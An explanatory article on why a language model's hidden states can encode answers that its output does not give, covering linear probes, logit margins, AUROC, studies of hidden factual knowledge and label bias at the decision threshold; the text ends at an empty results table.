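# When a language model's internal state and its stated answer disagree

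## Hidden states, output probabilities and text

A language model is a program that continues a text one word at a time. Before each word, it computes many intermediate numbers, and these can indicate one answer while the model outputs another. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logic questions, half of which had the correct answer NO. The model answered YES to all 1,200, but a simple classifier using its intermediate numbers could tell the YES questions from the NO questions with about 90% accuracy.

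Interest in this kind of gap dates from 2022 and 2023. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find "what language models know, distinct from what they say". Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal numbers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported a 40-point gap on one benchmark between such a classifier's accuracy and that of the model's own answers. Concerns about honesty and oversight motivate this work. Developers train models to imitate human text or to please human raters, and neither goal guarantees truthful answers. Burns and colleagues point out that imitation can pass on common misconceptions and that raters can't mark down errors they don't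 notice. If the internal numbers still track the truth in such cases, an overseer can check the text against them.

### From a question to a word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose workings Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out in full. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Both add their results to the list that was already there:

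new list = old list + attention result + feed-forward result

The list of numbers at one layer and one position is a hidden state. (Many papers call it an activation, or a state of the "residual stream", after the running sum.) Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per position at each layer, so a question of 200 tokens produces about 26 million numbers. Information moves only forwards through the text, so only the last position has access to the whole question. The model's next word depends on the hidden state there.

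At the top of the stack the model multiplies that last hidden state by a matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The last step is decoding, which chooses the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program then appends the token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, without revising earlier tokens. Azaria and Mitchell show how this process alone can produce a falsehood. "Smallest" is a likely next word after "Pluto is the", but few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest". An early version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar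 system, when it is the second largest.

If a model answering a yes-or-no question assigns a logit of 2.0 to YES and 1.5 to NO, and every other token is too unlikely to matter, the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.48. YES therefore has a probability of 7.39 / 11.87, or 62%, and NO has 38%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, called the logit margin. Here the margin is 0.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) gives the same 62%. Greedy decoding will answer YES every time, while sampling will answer NO in roughly 38 runs out of 100. With a margin of 5, the probability of YES would be more than 99%, but greedy decoding would produce the same text.

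The margin is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, where the weights are the matrix column for YES minus the column for NO. If the decoder may choose only between those two words, the sign of this sum determines the answer, as Villuri and colleagues note. A right answer can therefore be lost at the end in two ways. The weights may miss the part of the hidden state that carries it, or the sum may rank the questions well but have the same sign for all of them.

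### Three levels of access

Someone who wants to know which answer a model favours may have only its text, its text and output probabilities, or both of those and its hidden states. Every user sees the text. Only people who run the model can access its hidden states, which means its developer or, if its weights are downloadable, anyone with the hardware.

Access to output probabilities is patchier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned any on request. Providers that do return them tend to limit the number of tokens covered. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that gives the logarithm of the probability of each token written, plus at most five alternatives at each position. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns probabilities for only the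 20 most likely tokens, Anthropic has never returned any, and OpenAI no longer does so for its GPT-5 models. The claim about GPT-5 may be too broad, since the title of a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, implies that at least one of those models returned them for a while. A short list is often enough for a yes-or-no question, because both words will usually be on it.

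The text depends on the output probabilities, which depend on the last hidden state. So the text can't contain any information about the right answer that was missing from that hidden state, as Villuri and colleagues argue formally. A classifier on hidden states still won't necessarily beat the output, because it is one crude reading of the hidden state, often based on a few dozen or a few hundred examples, while the model's own readout had vastly more training.

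"Output" can mean the text or the output probabilities, and much of the disagreement in this field depends on which one an author means. Li and colleagues found a 40-point gap in accuracy between a classifier and the answers that a model generated. Burns and colleagues compared their method with output probabilities, after moving the cut-off so that both answers came up equally often, and found an average advantage of 4 points (71.2% against 67.2%). The models and questions also differed, so the difference between 40 and 4 doesn't measure the value of seeing the probabilities. Both results are cited as evidence that models know more than they say, although they measure different things.

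### Linear probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state, for instance whether the statement that the model has just processed is true. Most probes are linear, and a common form is

p = sigmoid(θ · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the cut-off. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1; it is the same function that turned a margin of 0.5 into 62%. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states for statements already known to be true or false, labels them 1 or 0, and adjusts θ and b until p is close to the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, and they would then learn little about the model from the classifier's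 success.

A linear probe and the logit margin are both weighted sums with a cut-off. The probe's weights come from labelled examples and can apply to any layer, whereas the margin's weights come from the model's own training and apply only to the last hidden state.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can memorise a small training set, so it should be judged by its score on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Li and colleagues held out a random fifth of their question-and-answer pairs. Azaria and Mitchell, who used a small neural network rather than a linear probe, trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. For example, they could train it on topics that included cities and animals, then test it on chemical elements. Its average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for another. Villuri and colleagues held out one entire logical structure at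 a time. Holding out a whole category is a harder test than holding out random examples, because a probe that has only learned the vocabulary of one subject will fail on another.

Even a good held-out score shows only that a probe can decode the answer from the hidden states. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that when a probe finds the right answer on exactly those questions where the model's text is wrong, this does not show that the logits lack the information. Establishing that requires examining the logits.

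Comparing a probe with a logit margin requires a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off chosen for either, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three valid conclusions have logit margins of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 0.3 and 0.1, the valid conclusion has the higher margin in five of the six possible valid-invalid pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. But all five margins are above zero, so greedy decoding answers YES to everything. Using the text alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

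AUROC does not measure calibration, that is, whether answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. It can also overstate how well a probe tells right answers from wrong ones, because a probe that scores answers to many questions together can do well just by recognising which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore separates comparisons across questions from comparisons between answers to the same question, where recognising hard questions does not help.

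### Scoring an answer from the output

A probe scores every candidate answer, so a fair comparison also requires a score from the model's output. This score can be computed in several ways.

The most direct measure is the probability of generating the answer, which Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) write as P(a|q) in *Inside-Out*, for an answer a and a question q. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.2. Every further token multiplies the score by a number below 1, which lowers the scores of long answers. A common remedy is to take the nth root of the score for an answer of n tokens, which gives the two-token answer a score of about 0.45.

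The alternative is to ask the model to judge an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability of (A), which they call P(True). This requires a second query and its output probabilities, but no access to hidden states. When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers, which is uninformative if taken at face value. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC.

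The two scores can disagree sharply about the same model. Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model's probability of generating "BMW" was 0.761, and its probability of generating "Volvo Buses" was practically zero. When they asked the model whether "Volvo Buses" is correct, P(True) was 0.980. P(True) was also 0.980 for "BMW Group", so it didn't distinguish the two answers, but anyone looking only at P(a|q) would have concluded that the output probabilities gave no support to "Volvo Buses". Across three models and four kinds of fact, P(True) ranked answers better than either version of P(a|q) in every case.

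Multiple-choice questions can also be scored by listing the answers with letters and comparing the probabilities of the letters. Whether a probe of the hidden states does better than the output can depend on which output score is used. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, built a simple probe from 50 labelled questions, using the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. They tested it on 12 models and three general-knowledge benchmarks. The probe did worse than the best lettered-option score in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. In 34 of the 36, it did better than cloze scoring, which uses the probability of the answer's own words, much as P(a|q) does. Kadavath and colleagues give a reason to expect weak cloze scores. A model that can't see the options has to divide its probability among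 "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other wording of the same answer.

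## Knowing an answer without producing it

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but wrote something else. The text looks the same in both cases. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More than They Show*, looked for the difference in hidden states. They found that information about truthfulness was concentrated in the tokens of the answer itself, and that probes detected errors much better when they read those tokens. In "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine", for example, the probe should read the token "Paris". They also found that a model can encode the right answer to a question and still consistently generate a wrong one.

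Their error detectors did not carry over from one dataset to another, and they concluded that models have no universal way of encoding truthfulness. So a researcher can't train a probe on film trivia and assume it will work on arithmetic. A probe may also detect only that the model is uncertain, and, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, a model that can tell an answer is wrong doesn't necessarily know the right one.

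### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge by how well a score ranks many answers to the same question. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. The plausible answers to "What is the capital of France?" are then all the names of cities. A few of these are right ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and the rest are wrong. A scoring function S uses the model to give each answer a number, and K is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher number:

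K = (number of pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (total number of pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. If the question has several wordings, K is the average over all of them. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording, and 0 otherwise. K is close to an AUROC computed within a single question.

This avoids judging a model by one generated answer, which may change with the decoding method or the wording of the question. It also means that a model has as many values of K as there are ways of scoring its answers. External scores may use only the output probabilities, whereas internal scores may use the hidden states too. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if there is an internal score for which

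average K (internal score) > highest average K of any external score + Δ

Here Δ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences. Gekhman and colleagues set it with a paired t-test at the 5% level. They add that a probe used for the internal score must not have been trained on the facts in the test, because a probe trained on those facts could supply the knowledge itself.

The Volvo B58, the bus that Gemma 2 9B attributed to BMW, shows how the calculation works. The table gives four scores for each of six candidate answers: the model's probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, P(True) and a probe's score.

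| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
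| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correct pairs, and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, which gives none. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and leaves two correct pairs. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so K* is 1.

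But a perfect K doesn't depend on how large the scores are. The probe's output is meant to be the probability that an answer is right, and its highest value here is 0.465. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would reject all six candidates, including both right ones. "Volvo" also scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group" (0.080 against 0.065). The hidden states contain enough information to rank these answers, but most people would mean more than that if they said the model knows who makes the bus.

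### The test on three models

Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested the models on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. A model can do reasonably well by guessing a capital city, since there are only about 200, but someone's spouse could be any of billions of people.

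Some questions, such as whom a person married, have too many possible answers to score them all, so the researchers used the models to generate candidates. For each question, they took the greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This produces wrong answers that the model is prone to give, such as "BMW". For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the dataset's answer, so the researchers added it by hand. To save computation, they used only one wording of each question.

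Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each candidate meant the same as the dataset's answer. The researchers labelled 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the judge could recognise right answers. But it also found nearly all the right answers, whereas exact string matching would have found only 19% to 40%, depending on the relation.

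The internal score was a linear probe that took the hidden state after the model had processed a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. The positive example was the correct greedy answer, and the negative example was a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2. Most earlier work had used one of two other methods. One was to label whatever the model generated, but then the right answers come mostly from questions the model knows and the wrong answers from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn to tell known questions from unknown ones. The other was to pair true answers with invented false ones, which are often improbable, so the probe may learn only how probable an answer is.

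The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K*. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. This is a relative gap, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because P(True) worked well on that model. The probe's lead over the two generation-based scores was considerably larger, so Gekhman and colleagues would have reported much more hidden knowledge in Llama if they had left out P(True).

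### Answers that never turn up in 1,000 samples

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For some of these, the probe still ranked the correct answer first once the researchers had added it to the list. The paper's introduction reports that on 9% of questions, the probe scored the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it. A stricter count gives 7.2%, including only questions where no sampled answer was correct, the dataset's answer had a probability below 0.01, and K* was 1.

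The condition on probability can't explain much of the difference, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 should appear about ten times in 1,000 samples. The 9% may include questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where the model sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". The 7.2% is the better figure for the claim that a model can rank an answer perfectly and almost never produce it. Both figures depend on K*, which a single mislabelled candidate can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

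If a probe ranks answers better than the model's own probabilities do, it should also help choose among sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by using several methods to pick one answer per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Selection method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
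| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Same, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 points. Picking the most probable sample, which needs no hidden states, already gave 1.1 of those points. The remaining 1.4 may overstate what the hidden states add, because the comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score. The jump to 32.0% is much larger but can't be achieved in practice, because it requires adding the right answer to the list of candidates in advance. It measures how much accuracy the models lose because they never generate the right answer as a candidate.

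The models' order in this table is also the reverse of their order by K gap. Gemma, with a gap of 57%, gained one point from the probe, while Llama, with a gap of 14%, gained 3.3 points. Choosing an answer depends only on which one is ranked first, whereas K measures correct ordering anywhere in the list. A probe can therefore raise K substantially by moving right answers from the bottom of the list to the middle, without changing which answer is chosen.

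### Three output scores against a trained probe

The definition compares the internal score with every possible external score. One good probe is enough to show that hidden states support a certain ranking, but no finite number of weak external scores can show that the output doesn't support it. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, after finding in early experiments that asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked poorly. They didn't report on other obvious candidates, such as a combination of the three, or an answer's probability divided by its probability without the question, which would remove the advantage of common names like BMW. They therefore showed only that the models have knowledge that those three scores miss.

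The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations as the test, while the external scores had no training. This advantage is separate from the probe's access to hidden states. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to train a classifier on features of the output, or to tune the P(True) query, and then measure how much of the gap remained.

The information about the bus probably came from the model, which answers part of this objection. The researchers removed overlaps between the training and test facts, and a linear probe can't learn who makes the Volvo B58 from training on other products. Halving the training set to 1,000 questions made almost no difference, so the probe seems to need labels mainly to find where the hidden state encodes correctness. These results don't show whether a trained reading of the output would have found the same information,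 or whether the information is peculiar to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for model-specific information by training probes on another model's hidden states.

When the right answer never appeared among the samples, the probe may have favored it partly for its wording. Every positive example in the probe's training matched the wording of the dataset's answer, and every negative example was a high-temperature sample. The probe could therefore have learned in part what the dataset's names look like, for instance that they tend to be full official names. In the test, the answer added by hand also has that wording, while the wrong candidates have whatever wording the model gave them. One way to measure this effect would be to add wrong answers from the same dataset, such as another bus maker, and count how often the probe ranked them first. The effect may be small, but the 7.2%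 depends on it more than the average K does.

### Right answers among the likely tokens

Some of the evidence cited for hidden knowledge comes entirely from the output. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, asked models for facts and examined the tokens that had high probability but did not appear in the answer. A model asked for the capital of Washington state, for example, may write "Seattle" while giving "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k tokens with the highest logits. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5.

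The second number, 57.9%, is doubtful because it is higher than any average of their detailed results for the same model could be. Those results give a Hits@5 of 48.3% for the most common subjects, 42.4% for less common ones and 36.9% for the rarest. The matching rule is also very loose. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "San" from "San Diego" would count as a hit for "San Francisco". With k at 100, Llama 3 8B reaches about 90% on common subjects, but with that many tokens, many of the hits could be accidental. On questions about books, Llama 3 8B scores 67.8% and the much larger Llama 3 70B scores 44.2%. Tao and colleagues conclude from results like these that larger models don't necessarily have richer memories, but the results could equally be a reason to distrust the measure.

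A second experiment is a better measure of how much a different decoder could recover. The prompt had told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and Tao and colleagues suspected that this option was hiding right answers. They removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the list of likely ones, took the most likely token that remained, and let the model continue from there. On common DBpedia subjects, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6%. More than half of that model's original responses on DBpedia were uninformative, so the filter turned only a small fraction of them into right answers. The largest gain was for Llama 3 70B, from 11.2% to 23.0%, and the smallest was for Mistral 7B, from 16.5% to 16.7%.

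Gekhman and colleagues' definition excludes this effect, whatever its true size, because these answers are visible in the output probabilities. Hits@5 might even count the Volvo B58 question as a success, since "Volvo" was the second most probable of the six candidates in the table.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

P(True) beat both generation-based scores throughout Gekhman and colleagues' study, and all three scores come from the model's output. So a model can recognise an answer that it can't recall, and we can see this without examining its hidden states. We should expect this, because verifying an answer takes one choice between two tokens, whereas generating it takes several choices in a row, each from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) adds that many questions have several right answers, which compete for probability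 when the model generates, but a verifier can accept all of them.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked this gap during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a given substance was the cure. Verification always came first, and for a while it was well above chance when generation was still close to zero. In most models the gap closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to generate the old ones collapsed, but the ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off.

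On this account, an answer that a model can verify but never generates may just be a fact that appeared too rarely in its training data. Gekhman and colleagues' questions probably include many such facts, as greedy decoding got only 21.2% of them right. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers since 2002. For older events, the models could often verify an answer they couldn't produce. For more recent events, this gap closed for stock prices and basketball scores but never fully closed for lottery numbers, which few people write about.

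They also found a reason not to treat verification as knowledge. After they retrained the models with a new answer to each question, the models generated only the new answer but still verified the old one as correct too. A right answer can therefore get a high score on a measure like P(True) just because several answers do, as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" did. K avoids this problem because it requires the right answer to score higher than the wrong ones.

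*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) separates verification from generation even more sharply, with a mathematical result about models that judge a response by how far training has changed its probability. Such a model can become an accurate judge even if training raises the probability of correct responses by no more than a constant factor. A response whose probability doubles from one in a billion will still almost never appear. The paper's experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. A trained model with a billion parameters accurately distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones but couldn't generate a single correct one. So even if an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, or a million, the output probabilities may still contain the information needed to identify it, as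 a ratio between two tiny numbers.

The gap between knowing an answer and producing it doesn't seem to disappear as models improve, at least on hard questions. In *UQ* (2025), as models became more capable, they improved faster at judging other models' answers than at answering the questions themselves.

### Other ways to get the answer into the text

If the problem is recall, a different prompt may produce an answer that repeated sampling from the original prompt does not. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' text output. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it on Wikipedia. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model that can name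 the venue of Oasis's first gig should also be able to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, they failed on 11% or 12%. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to generate the answer, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may be able to elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

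Their definitions make the gap between encoded and known facts look larger than it would under a single standard. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. They chose this asymmetry deliberately, reasoning that reproducing a fact once proves it is stored, while a model that really knows it should be able to answer reworded questions. The Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, may also help a model work out an answer it hasn't stored. However, their result on reasoning is some evidence that the encoding test measures something real. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test.

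In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B on the same four relations, with reasoning on and off. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model, even though the questions needed no chain of deductions. The improvement was often greater with many samples than with one, so reasoning did more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4%. Recalling related facts while reasoning also helped, although errors in those facts made a wrong final answer more likely.

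These models were larger than those in the 2025 study, so we can't tell whether reasoning would have led Gemma 2 9B to "Volvo Buses". But the 1,000 samples in that study all came from one short prompt that asked only for the answer, so a probe that outperforms them has not yet been shown to outperform the answers the same model might give after reasoning.

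## Answers lost at the decision threshold

Suppose a model is asked whether each of four conclusions is valid. Its logit margins (YES minus NO) are 5.0 and 4.2 for the two valid conclusions and 3.1 and 2.4 for the two invalid ones. All four margins are positive, so under greedy decoding the model answers YES every time and gets 50% right. But the valid conclusions have the two highest margins, so the model would get all four right if the threshold for answering YES were 3.6 instead of zero.

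This model ranks the conclusions perfectly but has a large threshold offset, meaning that its margins are far to one side of the point where the answer changes. Villuri and colleagues measure the offset as the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. In the example, the average is about 3.7 and the standard deviation about 1.0, so the offset is +3.7 standard deviations. They argue that such an offset explains most of the gap in the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions. If so, most of the missing answers could be recovered from the output probabilities without a probe.

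### The logic questions

The questions came from 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, each with 20 versions on different subjects. For each of the 600 versions, Villuri and colleagues gave the model the premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, once with the valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed from it by a single edit. In 527 cases the edit reversed the meaning, for instance by negating the sentence. The other edits swapped names or parts of the sentence, such as "application" and "module" in a claim about which one builds successfully.

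They held out one whole argument at a time and used only the other 29 to train a linear probe and choose the layer. They chose layer 18 every time.

Qwen3 0.6B's answers were exactly 50% accurate, although its logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.964. All 1,200 margins were positive, with an offset of +4.6 standard deviations, so the model answered YES every time. It also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules, and reversing the order of the two permitted answers made no difference.

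Some of this signal has little to do with logic, because an edited sentence can look implausible on its own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above chance. For negated conclusions, the AUROC without premises was 0.933. But for invalid conclusions that used the same words in different roles, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. So the model uses the premises, but the headline figures depend heavily on reversed sentences, which make up 88% of the invalid conclusions and are the easiest to spot from the wording. This check used only probes, so we don't know how much of the margin's 0.887 depends on the premises.

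### Moving the cut-off

To correct the answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number, the margin at which YES should change to NO. They again fitted it on 29 arguments and tested it on the thirtieth. The best cut-off, about 2.93, raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. That margin corresponds to a 95% probability of YES, so for this model and this prompt, a conclusion with that probability is borderline.

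The cut-off can be set without labelled examples. Placing it at the median margin, so that half of the answers become NO, also gave 81.0%. However, this relies on knowing that exactly half of the conclusions were valid. The method can't be used on a single question, and people with a batch of real questions usually don't know what share should get a YES.

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted number. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the offset fell from +4.64 standard deviations to +0.01. The margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after). Villuri and colleagues conclude that the examples worked mainly by moving the margins back to the centre. The examples also changed the order of the questions considerably, though the new order was not much better. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, whereas a pure shift would have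 given 1.

Worked examples also make the comparison with the probe fairer, since the probe had labels for 1,160 questions and the model at first had none. With four examples, the model came within 9 points of the probe's 89.8% accuracy. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a stricter comparison, in which a model trained on the same kind of labelled examples as the probe did better than the probe. It warns against treating a probe's higher accuracy as evidence of latent knowledge. Letting Qwen3 0.6B reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could achieve this, so reasoning probably added computation as well as moving the threshold.

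The offset depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), and beyond about two standard deviations it was no better than chance. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model with nearly all its margins on one side of the threshold must score about 50% on a balanced test. The prompts had much less effect on the ranking, as the AUROC of the margin varied between an eighth and a half as much as accuracy did within a model. A cut-off fitted for one phrasing may not suit another. When the offsets of two phrasings differed by two standard deviations, a cut-off taken from one gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on the other.

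A prompt can also move the margins on purpose. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts, and told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. For an ideal judge, this should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The margins of six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, moved by only 0.2 to 1.4. After that training, the margins of five of the six moved too far, by 3.7 to 10.9. The assistants' margins also varied more from text to text, so the larger shifts do not necessarily mean that the assistants gave the stated share more weight relative to the texts.

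In Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B, the offset towards YES seems to come from pretraining and to be worse in the smaller model. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B already had an offset of +2.6 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.91, so training on human ratings doesn't seem to be the cause, though it might seem a likely one because raters tend to like agreement. The base version of Qwen3 4B had an offset of only −0.2 standard deviations.

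### Earlier work on label bias

Researchers knew about this problem well before they connected it with hidden states. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews and asked it to label another as positive or negative. Changing the order of one set of four reviews moved the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that were common among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. These biases usually caused a simple shift in the output probabilities. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive at the normal cut-off of 50%, but a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

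To correct this, they replaced the review with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and checked which label the model preferred. In one example, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then rescaled the probabilities so that the labels were equally likely for the meaningless input, and applied the same scaling to real reviews. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks. The method barely worked on the logic questions, where Villuri and colleagues got only 55.9%, and different meaningless inputs gave estimates that varied by two standard deviations. The offset in the logic test apparently depends on the model being given actual premises and an actual conclusion.

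Label bias has also proved hard to remove. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) studied ten models on 279 classification tasks and found that the bias persisted in larger models, after instruction tuning, with examples in the prompt, and even after calibration.

Signal detection theory in psychology makes a similar distinction between how well an observer can tell two things apart (sensitivity) and how readily the observer gives one answer (the criterion). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and finds that models with different combinations of the two can look alike on standard calibration measures. In these terms, Qwen3 0.6B has good sensitivity and an extreme criterion. Villuri and colleagues add to the older work by measuring sensitivity in both the margin and the hidden states on the same questions, which shows how much of an apparent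 case of hidden knowledge is ordinary label bias.

### How much the probe adds

Villuri and colleagues repeated the logic test on the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. The table shows the results, including the probe's advantage, which they calculated before rounding.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
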